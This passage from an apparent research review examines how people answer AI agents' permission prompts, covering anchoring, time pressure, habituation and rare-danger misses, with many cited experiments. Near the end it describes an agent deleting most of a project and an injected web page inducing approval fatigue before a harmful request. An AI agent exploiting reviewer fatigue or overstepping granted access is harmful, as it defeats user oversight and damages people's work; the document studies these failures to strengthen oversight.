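The defense doesn't work for preferences. An agent can predict that a user will want an aisle seat, but the user's agreement is weak evidence that the prediction was right.

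### Ways to reduce the pull

An agent can ask for the person's answer before it shows its own. Labeling projects such as *WhoSaidIt* (2026) already show annotators a model's labels only after their first judgment. The research summary in *AI Watchdog* (2026) reports that committing to an answer first reduces overreliance in one-off decisions more reliably than explanations do. It also reports that three interventions meant to interrupt automatic acceptance failed in a study of 373 people who judged psychiatric patients' risk of violence, so the method doesn't work everywhere.

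Eickhoff's two-stage experiment adds the condition that people need the facts before they commit, or their own guess becomes the anchor. For the party, the agent could show the guest list, ask for a number, and mention its own estimate only if the two are far apart. This is harder with permission prompts, because the proposed action is itself the suggestion. The agent could ask "What should happen to these 412 records?", but that takes more effort to answer than a yes-or-no question, so it makes sense mainly for high-stakes or irreversible steps.

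Another approach is to make people look for reasons against the suggestion. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) tested several ways of getting people to question an AI's plan for a writing task. Asking them to examine the plan's assumptions reduced overreliance without adding mental load. Participants thought what-if questions were more helpful, so their opinions weren't a good guide to what worked.

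Reviewers can also see two conflicting answers instead of one, as in *Double Triangle Annotation* (2026), a method for labeling historical documents. Berzak and colleagues propose a related method in which people check the items where several programs agree and do the rest from scratch. This saves time, but it lets through any error that the programs share. Schroeder and colleagues found that GPT-4's labels matched Llama's better than either model's matched the majority labels of people working unassisted, so agreement between models can be poor evidence that people would agree with them.

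Shuffling the options is easy but helps an agent less than it helps a crowdwork requester. The advantage of the first position cancels out across a thousand workers, but a single user who answers once sees only one order, so shuffling just randomizes which option gets that advantage. It doesn't help against decoys either, since Eickhoff found a decoy effect even with documents in random order. *DelegationBench* (2026) found that varying the order of options brought ten language models' choices closer to human votes, but it didn't test how people respond to order. Leaving every option unselected and dropping the "(Recommended)" label from questions of taste would probably help a single user more.

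Every closed list should include "none of these" with room to type, because one question in eight in Ge and colleagues' test had no fitting option. "I can't tell" should be a separate choice for people who lack the information to decide. In Marcoccia and colleagues' experiments, people had to leave a blank or type their own words to decline. A visible button might work better, but nobody has tested this with agents' requests. When someone chooses "I can't tell", the agent would have to supply the missing facts or ask someone else. If it just repeats the question with the same suggestion, people will learn that the button only delays them.

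## Time pressure and interruption

People need time to read the facts in a request and to question any answer it suggests, but agents' requests often arrive when people have little time. The pathologists in the last section anchored more strongly on an AI system's estimates when they had a deadline. In some crowdwork experiments, though, a time limit did no measurable harm.

### Why haste lowers accuracy

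Psychologists often explain the tradeoff between speed and accuracy with an evidence-accumulation model. A person keeps a running total of evidence as it arrives, and some of that evidence is misleading. Evidence for "allow" pushes the total up, evidence for "refuse" pushes it down, and the person answers when it reaches an upper or lower threshold. When the person is hurried, both thresholds move closer to the starting point, so the answer comes sooner, but a little misleading evidence can be enough to make it wrong.

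In the simplest version, each threshold is a distance a from the starting point, and the total drifts towards the right answer at an average speed v. With the random variation in the evidence set to 1, the results are:

P(right answer) = 1 / (1 + e^(−2av))

average time = (a / v) × (2P − 1)

Suppose an office manager gets 95% of decisions right and takes 30 seconds on average. If haste halves a, the amount of evidence the manager needs before deciding, the average time falls to about 10 seconds and accuracy to 81%. Doubling a would raise accuracy to 99.7% and the average time to about 66 seconds. If the screen shows nothing that separates a harmful request from a harmless one, v, the rate at which the manager gathers evidence, is zero, and the manager is right half the time, however long they look.

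The model may also explain why anchoring does more harm when people decide in haste. If a wrong suggestion starts the careful manager's total a third of the way to the wrong threshold, accuracy falls from 95% to 86%. The same head start takes the hasty manager's total two thirds of the way, and accuracy falls from 81% to 41%.

These figures are only illustrations, since psychologists developed the model mainly for choices that take a second or two. Pressure can also help people concentrate, which would raise v in the model. *Cognitive Exoskeleton* (2025), which uses a model of this kind to simulate people answering timed mathematics questions, calls time pressure "a mixed blessing" because it can improve focus but also cause anxiety and errors.

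People who answer an agent can be under pressure for several reasons. A deadline makes them stop looking for evidence sooner. If they are paid per item, every extra second costs them money. If the agent sits idle until they reply, they feel that they are holding up the job, even if nobody has set a limit. If the request interrupts other work, they want to get back to it, and they also have to remember what the agent was working on.

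### Crowdwork against the clock

In *Embracing Error to Enable Rapid Crowdsourcing*, Krishna, Hata and colleagues (2016) deliberately rushed workers. Workers watched a stream of images that changed every tenth of a second and pressed a key whenever they saw a target, such as a dog. The researchers told them in the instructions they would miss some.

Workers took about 0.4 seconds to react, so several more images went by before they pressed the key. To work out which image each worker had meant, the researchers showed the same images to five workers in different orders. An image of a dog came shortly before a keypress in most of the orders, while the images around it changed each time. The software estimated the probability that each image was the intended one, based on how long before each keypress it had appeared, then combined the probabilities across workers.

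Five hurried workers together spent half a second on each image, while three workers at their own pace together spent 5.1 seconds. In each group, 97% of the images picked out were correct, but the hurried workers found only 81% of the target images, compared with 96% for the unhurried ones. If the targets had been harmful requests, the hurried workers would have missed 19% of them instead of 4%, while taking a tenth of the time. Ten hurried workers found as many targets as the three unhurried ones in a fifth of the time.

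The loss depended on what people were looking for. They found 94% of the dogs but only 74% of the pictures of people eating breakfast, which can look very different from one another. When asked to spot images *without* a dog, they found just 31%, and reached 90% only when the stream was slowed to half a second per image. People may have similar trouble with permission prompts, where the danger is often something missing, such as a backup. An agent's user also answers alone, so no one else's answer can correct a slip.

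A second group of experiments gave people more time to make a harder judgment. In *Crowdsourcing Relevance Assessments* (2016), Maddalena, Basaldella and colleagues asked crowdworkers how relevant documents were to a search topic. They report that time limits improved the judgments and that 25 to 30 seconds per document worked best.

The fuller account in Maddalena's thesis, *Crowdsourcing Relevance*, is better evidence that time limits do no harm than that they improve judgments. In one experiment, each document disappeared after 30, 15, 7 or 3 seconds, though workers could still answer afterwards. American workers' agreement with expert labels (Cohen's kappa) was 0.43, 0.52, 0.51 and 0.39 respectively. The 30-second score may be low because those documents always came first, while people were still learning the task. When other workers had the same limit for every document, agreement was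 about 0.50 with 15 seconds and 0.48 with 30. Without any limit, it had been 0.50 for American workers and 0.47 for Indian workers.

The figure of 25 to 30 seconds comes from an experiment that kept the total cost fixed. Each document was judged by 25 people for 6 seconds, five people for 30 seconds, three people for 50 seconds, or a combination in between, so the longest times had the fewest people to correct one another's mistakes. When three people judged each document at every duration, agreement rose until about 30 seconds and then leveled off or dipped slightly.

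Workers in that experiment also had to look at the document for the full allotted time before answering. With 30 seconds, American workers reached a kappa of 0.61, compared with 0.47 when they could move on early, and Indian workers reached 0.50, compared with 0.48. At around 15 seconds, the compulsory wait had no consistent advantage. Some of the benefit may therefore have come from stopping people from answering too fast.

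Both research groups chose tasks that showed all the evidence on the screen and had several people judge each item. Maddalena's workers also did worst on technical topics such as carbon monoxide poisoning, and the thesis suggests that time limits may suit general topics better. Judging a database command is more like judging a technical topic than a general one.

Requesters who pay per item can refuse to pay for mistakes. Krishna and colleagues argue that this threat makes workers slow and careful even on easy items, although pay per item might be expected to rush them. In 2009, Mason and Watts found that workers did more work at a higher rate, but the quality didn't improve. Crowdworkers can usually decide how many items to do, so a better rate gives them a reason to continue, but it doesn't reward extra care on any one item unless someone checks the answers. Marcoccia and colleagues found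 that paying for accuracy did raise it in their film quizzes. An agent that pays a stranger a flat fee and can't check the answer gives that person a reason to answer quickly.

### AI advice under time pressure

An agent's request usually contains a proposal, so experiments in which people judge an AI system's advice resemble it more closely than tasks involving dogs and documents do. In *Deciding Fast and Slow*, Rastogi, Zhang and colleagues (2020) had 47 crowdworkers predict whether students would pass a course, using facts such as absences and past failures. The workers practised on 15 students and learned that the AI was 85% accurate. They then judged 36 more students while seeing the AI's prediction for each. The researchers had reversed a correct prediction for eight of these students.

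Each person had 10, 15, 20 or 25 seconds per student, in randomly ordered blocks, and couldn't move on early. They rejected 48% of the reversed predictions with 10 seconds and 67% with 25. For the other students, where the AI was usually right, they disagreed with it only about 10% of the time at every duration. The extra time seems to have made people better at finding errors, not just more inclined to object. The estimate is imprecise, with a 95% interval of about 1.5 to 27 percentage points for the gain between 10 and 25 seconds.

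In a second experiment, with 479 people, Rastogi and colleagues tried to put the time where it would do most good. One group had 25 seconds when the AI's confidence was low and 10 when it was high. Another had the same times and also saw whether confidence was low or high. Overall accuracy was between 61% and 62% in every group, including people who worked without AI. The groups differed on the students for whom the AI was unsure and also wrong:

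| What people had | Right answers when the AI was unsure and wrong |
|---|---|
| No AI, 25 seconds | 61.8% |
| AI, 17.5 seconds for every student | 36.4% |
| AI, 25 seconds when it was unsure | 37.5% |
| AI, 25 seconds when it was unsure, with its confidence shown | 43.8% |

Extra time alone made almost no difference here. Also showing people the AI's confidence helped, but they still did far worse than those who had never seen its wrong prediction. Extra time lets people move away from an anchor, but they may need a reason to do so.

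In *Accuracy-Time Tradeoffs in AI-Assisted Decision Making under Time Pressure* (2023), Swaroop, Gajos and colleagues gave 316 participants logic puzzles that involved choosing a medicine for a sick alien. The AI recommended the best medicine 60% of the time, an acceptable but inferior one 20%, and a wrong one 20%. Some participants saw two timers, one for the 20-minute session and one that counted down 60 seconds for each puzzle and turned red at zero. Nothing happened if they ran over. The others saw no timers.

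| When advice appeared | Poor advice followed, no timers | Poor advice followed, timers | Score, no timers | Score, timers | Seconds per puzzle, no timers | Seconds per puzzle, timers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| With the puzzle | 41% | 59% | 77% | 74% | 76 | 41 |
| After a first answer | 36% | 44% | 79% | 76% | 79 | 55 |
| Never | – | – | 66% | 51% | 86 | 44 |

(The score gives half a point for an inferior but acceptable medicine.)

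People who saw the advice with the puzzle caught 59% of the poor recommendations without timers and 41% with them. Yet their overall score barely fell, because following the advice was quick and usually worked. The scores of people without advice fell by 15 points. A company that looked only at overall results could miss that hurrying its staff had made them worse at catching the AI's mistakes.

In an earlier experiment, Swaroop and colleagues gave 159 people alternating five-minute blocks with and without timers. The timers had no clear effect on how often people followed poor advice, apparently because people kept up the faster pace after the timers were gone. Someone who rushes through an agent's requests before a morning deadline may still be rushing in the afternoon.

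Other studies disagree about whether time pressure increases reliance on AI, perhaps partly because the pressure comes at different points. Swaroop and colleagues describe work by Cao and others in which people answered first and then saw the AI's advice. Cutting the time for the first answer had no consistent effect on reliance, while cutting the time to revise it usually made people rely on the AI less. People in a hurry seem to keep whichever answer is already in place, which is their own if they decided first but the agent's in a permission prompt.

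Rosbach and colleagues found that pathologists gave up correct judgments for wrong advice no more often with a deadline than without one. When they did so under a deadline, however, their estimates were further from the truth.

Padmakumar, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026) ran the study closest to everyday work with agents, *Offloading Score*. They gave 40 freelance developers either one hour or four to build a small web application with any AI tools they liked. A language model then used screen and keyboard recordings to estimate how many steps each person would have needed without AI. The score is the share of those steps that AI saved, so someone who took 60 steps instead of an estimated 100 would score 0.4. The average was 0.45 with one hour and 0.31 with four. Developers with one hour used the AI's output directly in 25.6% of their interactions with it and rejected it in 15.6%. For those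 with four hours, the figures were 11.9% and 22.8%.

Padmakumar and colleagues designed this experiment to validate their score, assuming that time pressure increases reliance. Simpler measures, such as the share of code that came from AI, showed no statistically clear difference. Using more of the AI's output is also not a mistake if the output is good.

### Several agents waiting for one person

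Many people now run several agents at once, and the agents can all stop at the same time. Wang, Liu and Wang (2026), in *When Should AI Agents Ask?*, give an example with two coding agents. One needs to know which time zone to use in a daily sales report. The other, working on a checkout, needs to know whether customers can combine a coupon with a loyalty discount. Their mathematical model calculates when agents should ask and which agent the person should answer first. It separately penalizes notifying the person, the time they take to answer, and each period that a task remains unfinished. But it assumes that every answer is correct, so in the model hurrying the person never causes a mistake.

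As a rough example, suppose four agents are waiting and the person spends 30 seconds on each request. The agents wait 30, 60, 90 and 120 seconds, or 300 in total. At 10 seconds per request, they wait 100 in total. If accuracy falls from 95% to 81%, as in the earlier example, the expected number of wrong answers rises from 0.2 to about 0.75. Answering faster saves the person 80 seconds and the agents 200, but adds about half a wrong answer on average. That may be acceptable for questions about the format of a report, but few owners would accept it for deletions.

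Switching between agents also takes time, because the person has to remember what the sales report is for and what they have already told that agent, then do the same for the checkout. Lasecki and others found that crowdwork took far longer when there were breaks between microtasks, and an agent's user may come back to a run after an hour of other work. If they need 15 seconds to remember what the run is about, a 30-second limit leaves only 15 for the decision. A short deadline could also cancel the benefit of showing people more context, as the consent ledger does, because they wouldn't have time to read it.

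None of the studies described here randomly assigned deadlines to agents' permission prompts. The nearest evidence is developers' own accounts in *Let the Agent Do It?*. One developer said that with three hours to deliver, "I'm not going to read anything", and another described often approving requests without much thought when in a rush. People who rush may differ in other ways from those who don't, and neither account shows how many harmful actions got through. A direct test would mix harmful requests with harmless ones, randomly give people 10 seconds, 30 seconds or no limit, and measure how often they catch the harmful requests and how often they reject the harmless ones.

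Until someone runs that test, it makes sense to remove pressure that serves no purpose. An agent can often continue with parts of the job that don't depend on the answer, so the person doesn't hold everything up. The software can make switching easier by grouping requests from the same run and repeating the goal at the top of each one. If a deadline is unavoidable, the agent should treat silence as a refusal, at least for actions that nobody can undo, so that a missed notification doesn't count as approval.

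For those actions, the software could also keep the "allow" button inactive for a few seconds, like the compulsory viewing time in Maddalena's experiment. But someone who has already decided to say yes may just wait for the button to become active.

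## Repeated requests and rare dangers

An office manager waiting for an inactive "allow" button to become active may already have answered thirty harmless prompts that morning and stopped reading them. This is habituation, the tendency to pay less attention to a prompt after seeing it repeatedly. Or the manager may still read every word but expect the next prompt to be harmless too, and so need stronger evidence before refusing. This is part of the prevalence effect, the tendency to miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare.

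Habituation depends on how many similar prompts a person has seen, while the prevalence effect depends on what share of them are harmful. A user who gets three prompts a week has little chance to become habituated, but may still have learned that the prompts are always harmless. In the terms used earlier for grading answers, habituation lowers sensitivity (d′) because people get no evidence from prompts they don't read. Expecting prompts to be harmless doesn't change sensitivity, but it shifts the threshold for saying yes.

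### Why a sensible person misses rare dangers

Moving the line can be perfectly reasonable. Suppose a reviewer's impressions of harmful and harmless requests follow two bell curves, as in the formula for d′, and the reviewer refuses whenever an impression lies more than c above the midpoint between the curves. If p is the share of requests that are harmful, the line that costs the least on average is:

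c = ln[((1 − p) / p) × (cost of a needless refusal / cost of a missed danger)] / d′

The catch rate is then Φ(d′/2 − c), where Φ turns a position on the bell curve back into a proportion. If half the requests are harmful, a reviewer with a d′ of 1.9 who treats both mistakes as equally bad has a c of 0 and catches 83% of the harmful ones. If one in a hundred is harmful, c rises to 2.4 and the catch rate falls to 7%, although the reviewer can tell harmful requests from harmless ones just as well as before. The reviewer now almost never refuses a harmless request and is right more than 99% of the time.

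The same reviewer would go back to catching 83% of dangerous requests if a missed danger were a hundred times as bad as a needless refusal, which may well be true of a deleted database. But the reviewer would then also refuse 17% of harmless requests, and few people who want their job finished would accept that.

### Rare targets in visual search

People don't work this out with a formula, but their judgments shift in the same direction. In the standard demonstration, Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005) had people search images for a target. According to *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect*, people missed 7% of targets when half the images contained one, and 30% when only 1% did. Other researchers have since found the effect in searches of baggage scans, mammograms and driving scenes.

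*The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) pooled 62 comparisons from 29 publications. Each compared people's performance when targets were rare, mostly appearing in 2% to 5% of images, with their performance when targets appeared in about half. When targets were rare, people's decision threshold shifted towards answering "no target" by an average of 1.8 standard deviations (95% interval 1.5 to 2.1). Their sensitivity, or ability to tell whether a target was present, differed by only 0.13, and the true difference could easily be zero. The 1.8 figure is probably too high because the small studies reported the largest shifts. The analysis also left out more than half of the eligible comparisons because the data needed to include them were missing.

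Expertise doesn't seem to protect people from missing rare dangers. Caruso and colleagues found no clear difference between novices and professionals such as radiologists. *Even expert mammographers can miss breast cancer cases* summarizes a study by Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe in which specialists missed 30% of cancers in ordinary clinical work, where cancers are rare, and 12% of the same cancers in a session where cancers were common.

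The rarity of each kind of danger also matters. The Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed* describes a game in which players looked for 78 kinds of illegal item. They spotted 92% of the items that appeared more than 1% of the time, but only 27% of items from the 30 kinds that appeared less than 0.15% of the time. Harmful agent actions are similarly varied, so even if one prompt in a hundred is harmful, a user may see a particular kind, such as an attachment made from forbidden data, only once in several years.

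Some of these misses may come from inattention after all. In *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026) had 60 people search for targets that appeared 10% or 50% of the time, and attributed most of the misses to drifting attention. *Rare targets are rarely missed in correctable search* (2007) attributes many misses to haste, since people speed up when targets are rare and can often correct the mistake if given the chance. If so, an undo button could let people reverse some dangerous approvals, but only when the action can still be undone a second later.

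Feedback after every answer makes the shift larger, according to Caruso and colleagues, presumably because people keep learning that "no target" was right. When people sort items into categories without feedback, they can instead stretch a category as its members become rarer. An agent's user is somewhere between these cases. Nobody marks their answers, but nearly every approval is followed by nothing bad, which works much like being told "correct". A refused action never runs, so the user seldom learns that a refusal was right. Some harm also goes unnoticed, at least at first. In the reports of file damage collected by Zhong and colleagues, where the user's awareness was known, about 10% of users noticed the damage only later and 8% didn't notice it at all.

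### Consent dialogs and browser warnings

Field studies of dialog boxes are closer to an agent's prompts than studies of visual search are, because a dialog box usually interrupts someone who is trying to do something else, whereas people doing a visual search are already trying to find something.

*Trained to accept?* (Böhme and Köpsell, 2010) tested twelve versions of a consent dialog on 80,000 users of an online privacy tool. The more the dialog resembled a software license agreement, the more people accepted it blindly. They had apparently learned from years of license agreements that such boxes have to be accepted, and applied the habit to a box they had never seen. Polite requests and button labels that presented the decision as voluntary made people less likely to consent, perhaps because they made the dialog look less like a license agreement. People may therefore respond to even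 an agent's first permission prompt with habits they formed on other software.

The largest field study had more hopeful results. In *Alice in Warningland*, Akhawe and Felt (2013) recorded how users responded to 25.4 million security warnings in Firefox and Chrome. Some warned of sites that spread malware or steal passwords (phishing). Others, called SSL warnings, appeared when the browser couldn't confirm a site's identity.

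| Warning | Firefox users who continued | Chrome users who continued |
|---|---|---|
| Malware | 7.2% | 23.2% |
| Phishing | 9.1% | 18.0% |
| Identity not confirmed (SSL) | 33.0% | 70.2% |

Malware and phishing warnings were almost always right, so these figures can be read as miss rates, with users catching between 77% and 93% of the dangers. SSL warnings are often false alarms caused by badly configured sites, so continuing past one is often sensible. Users were more likely to continue past SSL warnings than past malware or phishing warnings, though Firefox users still turned back at about two thirds of the SSL warnings. Most of an agent's permission prompts are for routine actions, so they signal real danger no more often than SSL warnings do.

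The gap between the two browsers' SSL warnings suggests that design matters too, though users weren't randomly assigned to browsers. Firefox's warning showed a policeman and used the word "untrusted" in its title. Firefox also saved exceptions, while Chrome repeated the warning on every visit. Someone who turned back from one site but visited another nine times would have a click-through rate of 50% in Firefox and 90% in Chrome. Chrome also blocked some important sites when their identity was in doubt, which removed warnings that people would have been most likely to heed. Akhawe and Felt estimate that the missing warnings could explain up to 15 points of the 37-point gap.

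People may dismiss a warning more readily when they see it often. In Chrome's own figures, the most common SSL error made up 56% of SSL warnings. Users continued past 82% of these, and about half of those who did took less than 1.7 seconds. Expired certificates made up 18% of warnings. Users continued past 57% of these, and half of those who did took up to 2.7 seconds. Akhawe and Felt attribute the difference to warning fatigue, though an expired certificate on a familiar site may simply be more surprising.

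Requiring extra clicks did little to stop people from bypassing browser warnings. Chrome's malware warning took two clicks to bypass and Firefox's took one, yet more Chrome users continued. Firefox's SSL warning took three steps to bypass, and about 85% of the users who reached the last step confirmed. People seem to decide once and then click through whatever remains, so a second "Are you sure?" on an agent's prompt would probably catch few mistakes. Hiding the facts behind a link is no better, since users opened Chrome's "Help me understand" text at only 1.6% of SSL warnings.

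### One dangerous command among routine prompts

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (August 2026) describes the largest experiment so far on permission prompts from an agent. A research vendor hired 1,053 professional testers for what they understood to be a coding study. They worked in a purpose-built test environment and knew they were being evaluated, but not on what. Partway through each session, the text of one permission prompt was replaced with a clearly dangerous command, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. Only the text changed, so approving it did no damage.

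The testers stopped 143 of the 1,053 commands, or 13.6% (95% interval, about 12% to 16%). Anthropic's automated classifier, a model that reviews each action in place of the user, blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%, including 800 that a tester had approved. The testers stopped only 6 of the 116 commands that the classifier missed, so using both in sequence would have stopped 943, hardly more than the classifier alone.

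The testers did worse as sessions went on, stopping about 17% of the dangerous commands that came early and about 5% of those that came after 50 or more prompts. The classifier's rate stayed the same.

Habituation may explain this fall, but the prevalence effect also predicts one. Someone who has seen n prompts, all harmless, and knows nothing else might put the chance that the next one is harmful at 1 / (n + 2). That is 14% after five prompts and 2% after fifty. So the testers had more and more reason to expect a harmless prompt, whether or not they were still reading. Anthropic doesn't report whether it randomized when each tester saw the command, or how many testers were in the late group. If it didn't randomize, the testers who got through fifty prompts may have been the ones who clicked quickly.

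Repetition during the session also can't explain most of the failure. If the testers had kept catching dangerous commands at their early rate, they would still have missed about five in six. They may already have been in the habit of approving requests before the session, as Böhme and Köpsell's users apparently were, or they may not have understood the commands.

Or they may not have cared, since the files weren't theirs and a sensible tester could assume that nothing in a test environment was worth protecting. Akhawe and Felt discuss a similar result from a laboratory study of browser warnings, where 46% of participants said they had clicked through because they felt safe in the lab or wanted to finish the task. A developer whose own work is at risk may do better than 13.6%, but how much better is unknown.

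Anthropic published no false rejection rate for the testers either, so nobody can calculate their sensitivity (d′). If they refused 3% of harmless prompts, their d′ would be about 0.8, which is poor but better than guessing. At 13.6%, it would be zero. But Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* does give a rate for an earlier version of the classifier, which wrongly blocked 0.4% of real actions by Anthropic's staff.

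The company published the experiment to justify turning on automated review by default for most of its subscribers, and it chose the commands, the setting and the comparison. Its earlier post was more cautious, and described the switch as "arguably a regression" for someone who reviews every action carefully. The experiment gives good reason to doubt that many testers were reviewing carefully. But the gap between 13.6% and 89% depends too much on the setting to show how human and automated review compare in ordinary work.

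### What users do with prompts in real work

Anthropic reports that people approve 97% of Claude Code's permission prompts in real use. The earlier post put the figure at 93%. The company takes the 97% rate as a sign that many users approve by reflex, and points out that the same users reject 39% of the plans Claude proposes.

The approval rate alone can't show whether users review requests carefully, since a careful user would also approve nearly all routine commands. People have more reasons to reject a plan than a routine command, because they may want a different approach even when the plan is harmless.

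Users' settings are stronger evidence. By June 2026, 49.5% of active users of the command-line version had written a rule that lets some commands run without a prompt. About 5% of users had a rule that covered every command. Another 43% had exempted a general-purpose program such as Python, which can do nearly anything, so in practice their rules also allowed almost any command. The share of users with such rules was growing by about one percentage point a week. About 62% of users had either turned prompts off or clicked "don't ask again" for commands, and a quarter of interactive sessions began with permission checks bypassed.

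So the 97% covers only the prompts that users still receive. The users most tired of prompts have largely switched them off, and the actions their agents take without review are not counted as approvals. Repeated prompts can do more damage than a falling catch rate would suggest, because a user who has switched them off catches nothing. Zhong and colleagues describe a user of the coding tool Cursor who disabled its deletion protection so that the agent could clear up some duplicate files. The agent later deleted 90% of the project.

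A long run of approvals can also mislead software that learns from it. *Let the Agent Do It?* warns that repeated approval may reflect fatigue rather than preference. If an agent concludes from forty quick approvals that its user is happy for it to send email without asking, it may be basing a permanent rule on the user's inattention.

An attacker could exploit the same weakness. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) notes that Anthropic and the AI company Perplexity call approval fatigue a core vulnerability, and that researchers at Google DeepMind expect attacks designed to cause it. For example, a malicious web page might lead an agent to ask for thirty harmless permissions before asking for a harmful one.

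### Fewer prompts, more approvals

If too many prompts wear people out, fewer should help. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) tested a popular way to reduce prompts, in which people write standing rules in advance.

The 113 participants, who had no professional software background, each supervised a simulated assistant through one scripted day of email, travel and errands. Eleven of the assistant's 18 actions were needed for the tasks the user had set, such as booking a $35 ride to the airport. The other seven were overreach, meaning they went beyond the task. For instance, the assistant offered to buy a $25 lounge pass, read the user's bank transactions, or announce the trip publicly. The descriptions of the actions were in plain language and gave the amount, recipient or data involved.

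One group of 34 people decided whether to approve each of the 18 actions. They stopped 59.6% of the overreach and refused about 6% of the necessary actions, for a d′ of about 1.8. A second group of 44 judged only the ten actions that a model had decided beforehand needed a person's approval. Those ten included all seven cases of overreach, and the group stopped 53.9% of the overreach.

A third group of 35 people first wrote four rules, one each for spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting things and reading private data. Each rule could be "allow", "ask" or "never". They saw an average of 10.9 prompts instead of 18, but stopped only about 40% of the overreach. After adjustment, this was 20 percentage points less than the first group stopped (95% interval 8 to 32).

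The rules did little direct harm. "Allow" rules let through 15 of the 245 overreaching actions in this group, while "never" rules blocked 31. But people had chosen "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, so the remaining 199 actions came back to them as prompts, and they approved 66.8% of those. People who had to decide on every action approved 40.3%. The group with rules had a higher approval rate for each of the seven actions, including reading the user's private messages, where its rate was 74% compared with 35% in the group without rules.

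The rules people chose affect that comparison. Someone who chose "never" for private data didn't see those prompts but would probably have refused them, so the approval rate is higher among the people who did see them. But this can't explain the whole difference. Counting everything the "never" rules blocked as a refusal and everything the "allow" rules let through as an approval, the group with rules still let about 60% of the overreach happen, against 40% in the first group. Yan also added participants to the rules group after random assignment had ended, but the difference was slightly larger among those assigned at random.

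Simple fatigue would predict the opposite, since people in the group with rules saw about 11 prompts and should have been more alert than people who saw 18. The prevalence effect doesn't explain the result either, because about half of the prompts in the group with rules were for overreach, compared with 39% in the group that saw everything, and that should have made people more suspicious. The group with rules didn't hurry, either. They took about 9 seconds per prompt, compared with about 8 for the group that saw everything, though they also had fewer easy cases to decide.

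Writing the rules may have made people feel that they had already dealt with the risk, or a prompt may have seemed already checked because their own rule had produced it. Yan's data can't show which explanation, if either, is right. People in all three groups felt equally in control. Participants in the group with rules approved 24 of the 56 overreaching actions that they had said, before the day began, an assistant should never take.

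Some of these approvals may not have been mistakes. In the group that saw everything, 30 of 34 people let the assistant phone the airport to confirm the flight. The call counted as overreach because nobody had asked for it, but many people would be glad of it. The day was also simulated, took about 11 minutes and put nobody's money at risk, so it is weak evidence about the fatigue that builds up over weeks.

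### Catch rates and the share of bad requests

The experiments with agents used very different shares of harmful requests, and the lowest catch rate does come from the one where harm was rarest:

| Experiment | Share of prompts that were bad | Bad prompts refused | Harmless prompts refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, one dangerous command per session | Below 2% in the longest sessions | 13.6% | Not published |
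| Yan, approval of every action | 39% | 59.6% | 6% |
| Hossain and colleagues, four interfaces | 50% | 45% to 76% | 8% to 14% |
| Yan, standing rules | About 52% | 33.2% | Not published |
| Yan, model chose what to ask | 70% | 53.9% | About 11% |

Only the first row shows the pattern. In the experiment by Hossain and colleagues, the catch rate varied by 31 percentage points between interfaces, even though half of the requests were harmful in each. In Yan's experiment, the group with the largest share of bad prompts did slightly worse than the group with the smallest.

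Even the contrast between the first row and the others has several possible causes besides rarity. The prompts interrupted Anthropic's testers during coding work, while participants in the other two studies had nothing to do but decide on requests. The testers read commands, whereas Yan's participants read sentences such as "Add $12 travel insurance to your trip". The three studies also used different groups of people (professional testers, members of the public without software jobs, and volunteers from social media), and their definitions of a bad request ranged from a clearly dangerous command to an unrequested phone call. Rarity may well explain much of the difference, but these experiments can't show how much.

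A better test would use one set of prompts and separately vary how many each person sees and what share are harmful. If the prevalence effect is at work, people who rarely see harmful prompts should refuse both harmful and harmless ones less often, with no change in sensitivity. If habituation is at work, sensitivity should fall as people see more prompts, even when the share of harmful ones stays constant. The experimenters would have to record how often people refuse harmless prompts as well as harmful ones, and give participants a personal stake in the outcome that they could lose.

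### Making rare dangers easier to catch

Nobody has found an easy cure for the prevalence effect in visual search. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* describes seven attempts by Wolfe and colleagues, including having two people search together and forcing people to answer more slowly. The only one that helped was inserting short bursts in which targets were common and people got immediate feedback. People then caught more of the rare targets but also raised more false alarms. Other work that Caruso and colleagues cite found that forced delays helped, so it remains unclear whether delaying the "allow" button would help. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, from January 2026, calls the effect "particularly stubborn" and tests extra probe trials as a remedy.

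An agent's software could copy the bursts by occasionally planting a dangerous-looking request that runs nothing and immediately telling users if they approve it. This would make harm seem more common and give users the feedback they normally lack. Anthropic's experiment shows that planting such a prompt is practical, but it didn't test whether people learn from one. Users would also refuse harmless requests more often. Some would resent the tests and might turn off the prompts.

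The obvious way to reduce habituation is to ask less often. Akhawe and Felt advise designers to work out, before releasing a system, how many warnings it will produce. Remembering earlier answers helps only if the exemptions stay narrow. Permission to run one named test program removes a repetitive prompt at little risk, but permission to run anything in Python removes the protection. Yan suggests that the software could notice repeated approvals for one recipient and offer a rule for that recipient alone, which the user would have to confirm. The confirmation is needed because repeated approvals may be a sign of fatigue, but it adds another prompt, which a tired user may approve in the same way as the rest.

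The prompts that remain shouldn't all look alike. A request to delete a database now often appears in the same box, with the same buttons, as a request to list the files in a folder. Böhme and Köpsell's results suggest that people carry their habits over to anything that looks familiar, so a distinct layout reserved for irreversible actions could get them to read more carefully. The layout would have to stay rare, because people would soon learn to click through it too if the software used it for every tenth command.

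## Combining answers and returning them to the agent

For an irreversible action, an agent could also ask several people and follow the majority. Whether one person answers or several, the agent then has to store the result and work out which actions it allows. Good answers can still lead to a bad action if the software combines them badly or the agent reads too much into them.

### What a majority vote adds

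Suppose five people judge a request, each is right 70% of the time, and their mistakes are independent. The majority is right whenever at least three of them are:

P = 10 × 0.7³ × 0.3² + 5 × 0.7⁴ × 0.3 + 0.7⁵ ≈ 0.84

A majority vote of 25 such people would be right 98% of the time. Condorcet's jury theorem, from 1785, holds that if independent judges are each better than chance, the probability that their majority is right approaches 100% as their number grows.

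Even so, the judges will usually disagree. Sasahara, Naito and Fujie (2026), in *A latent dimension of Condorcet's jury theorem for multiple AI advisers*, show that splits are normal among good independent judges, and that the margin of the vote is itself evidence. If both answers are equally likely beforehand, the odds that the majority is right are (0.7 / 0.3)^m, where m is the margin:

| Vote | How often it happens | Chance that the majority is right |
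|---|---|---|
| 5–0 | 17% | 99% |
| 4–1 | 39% | 93% |
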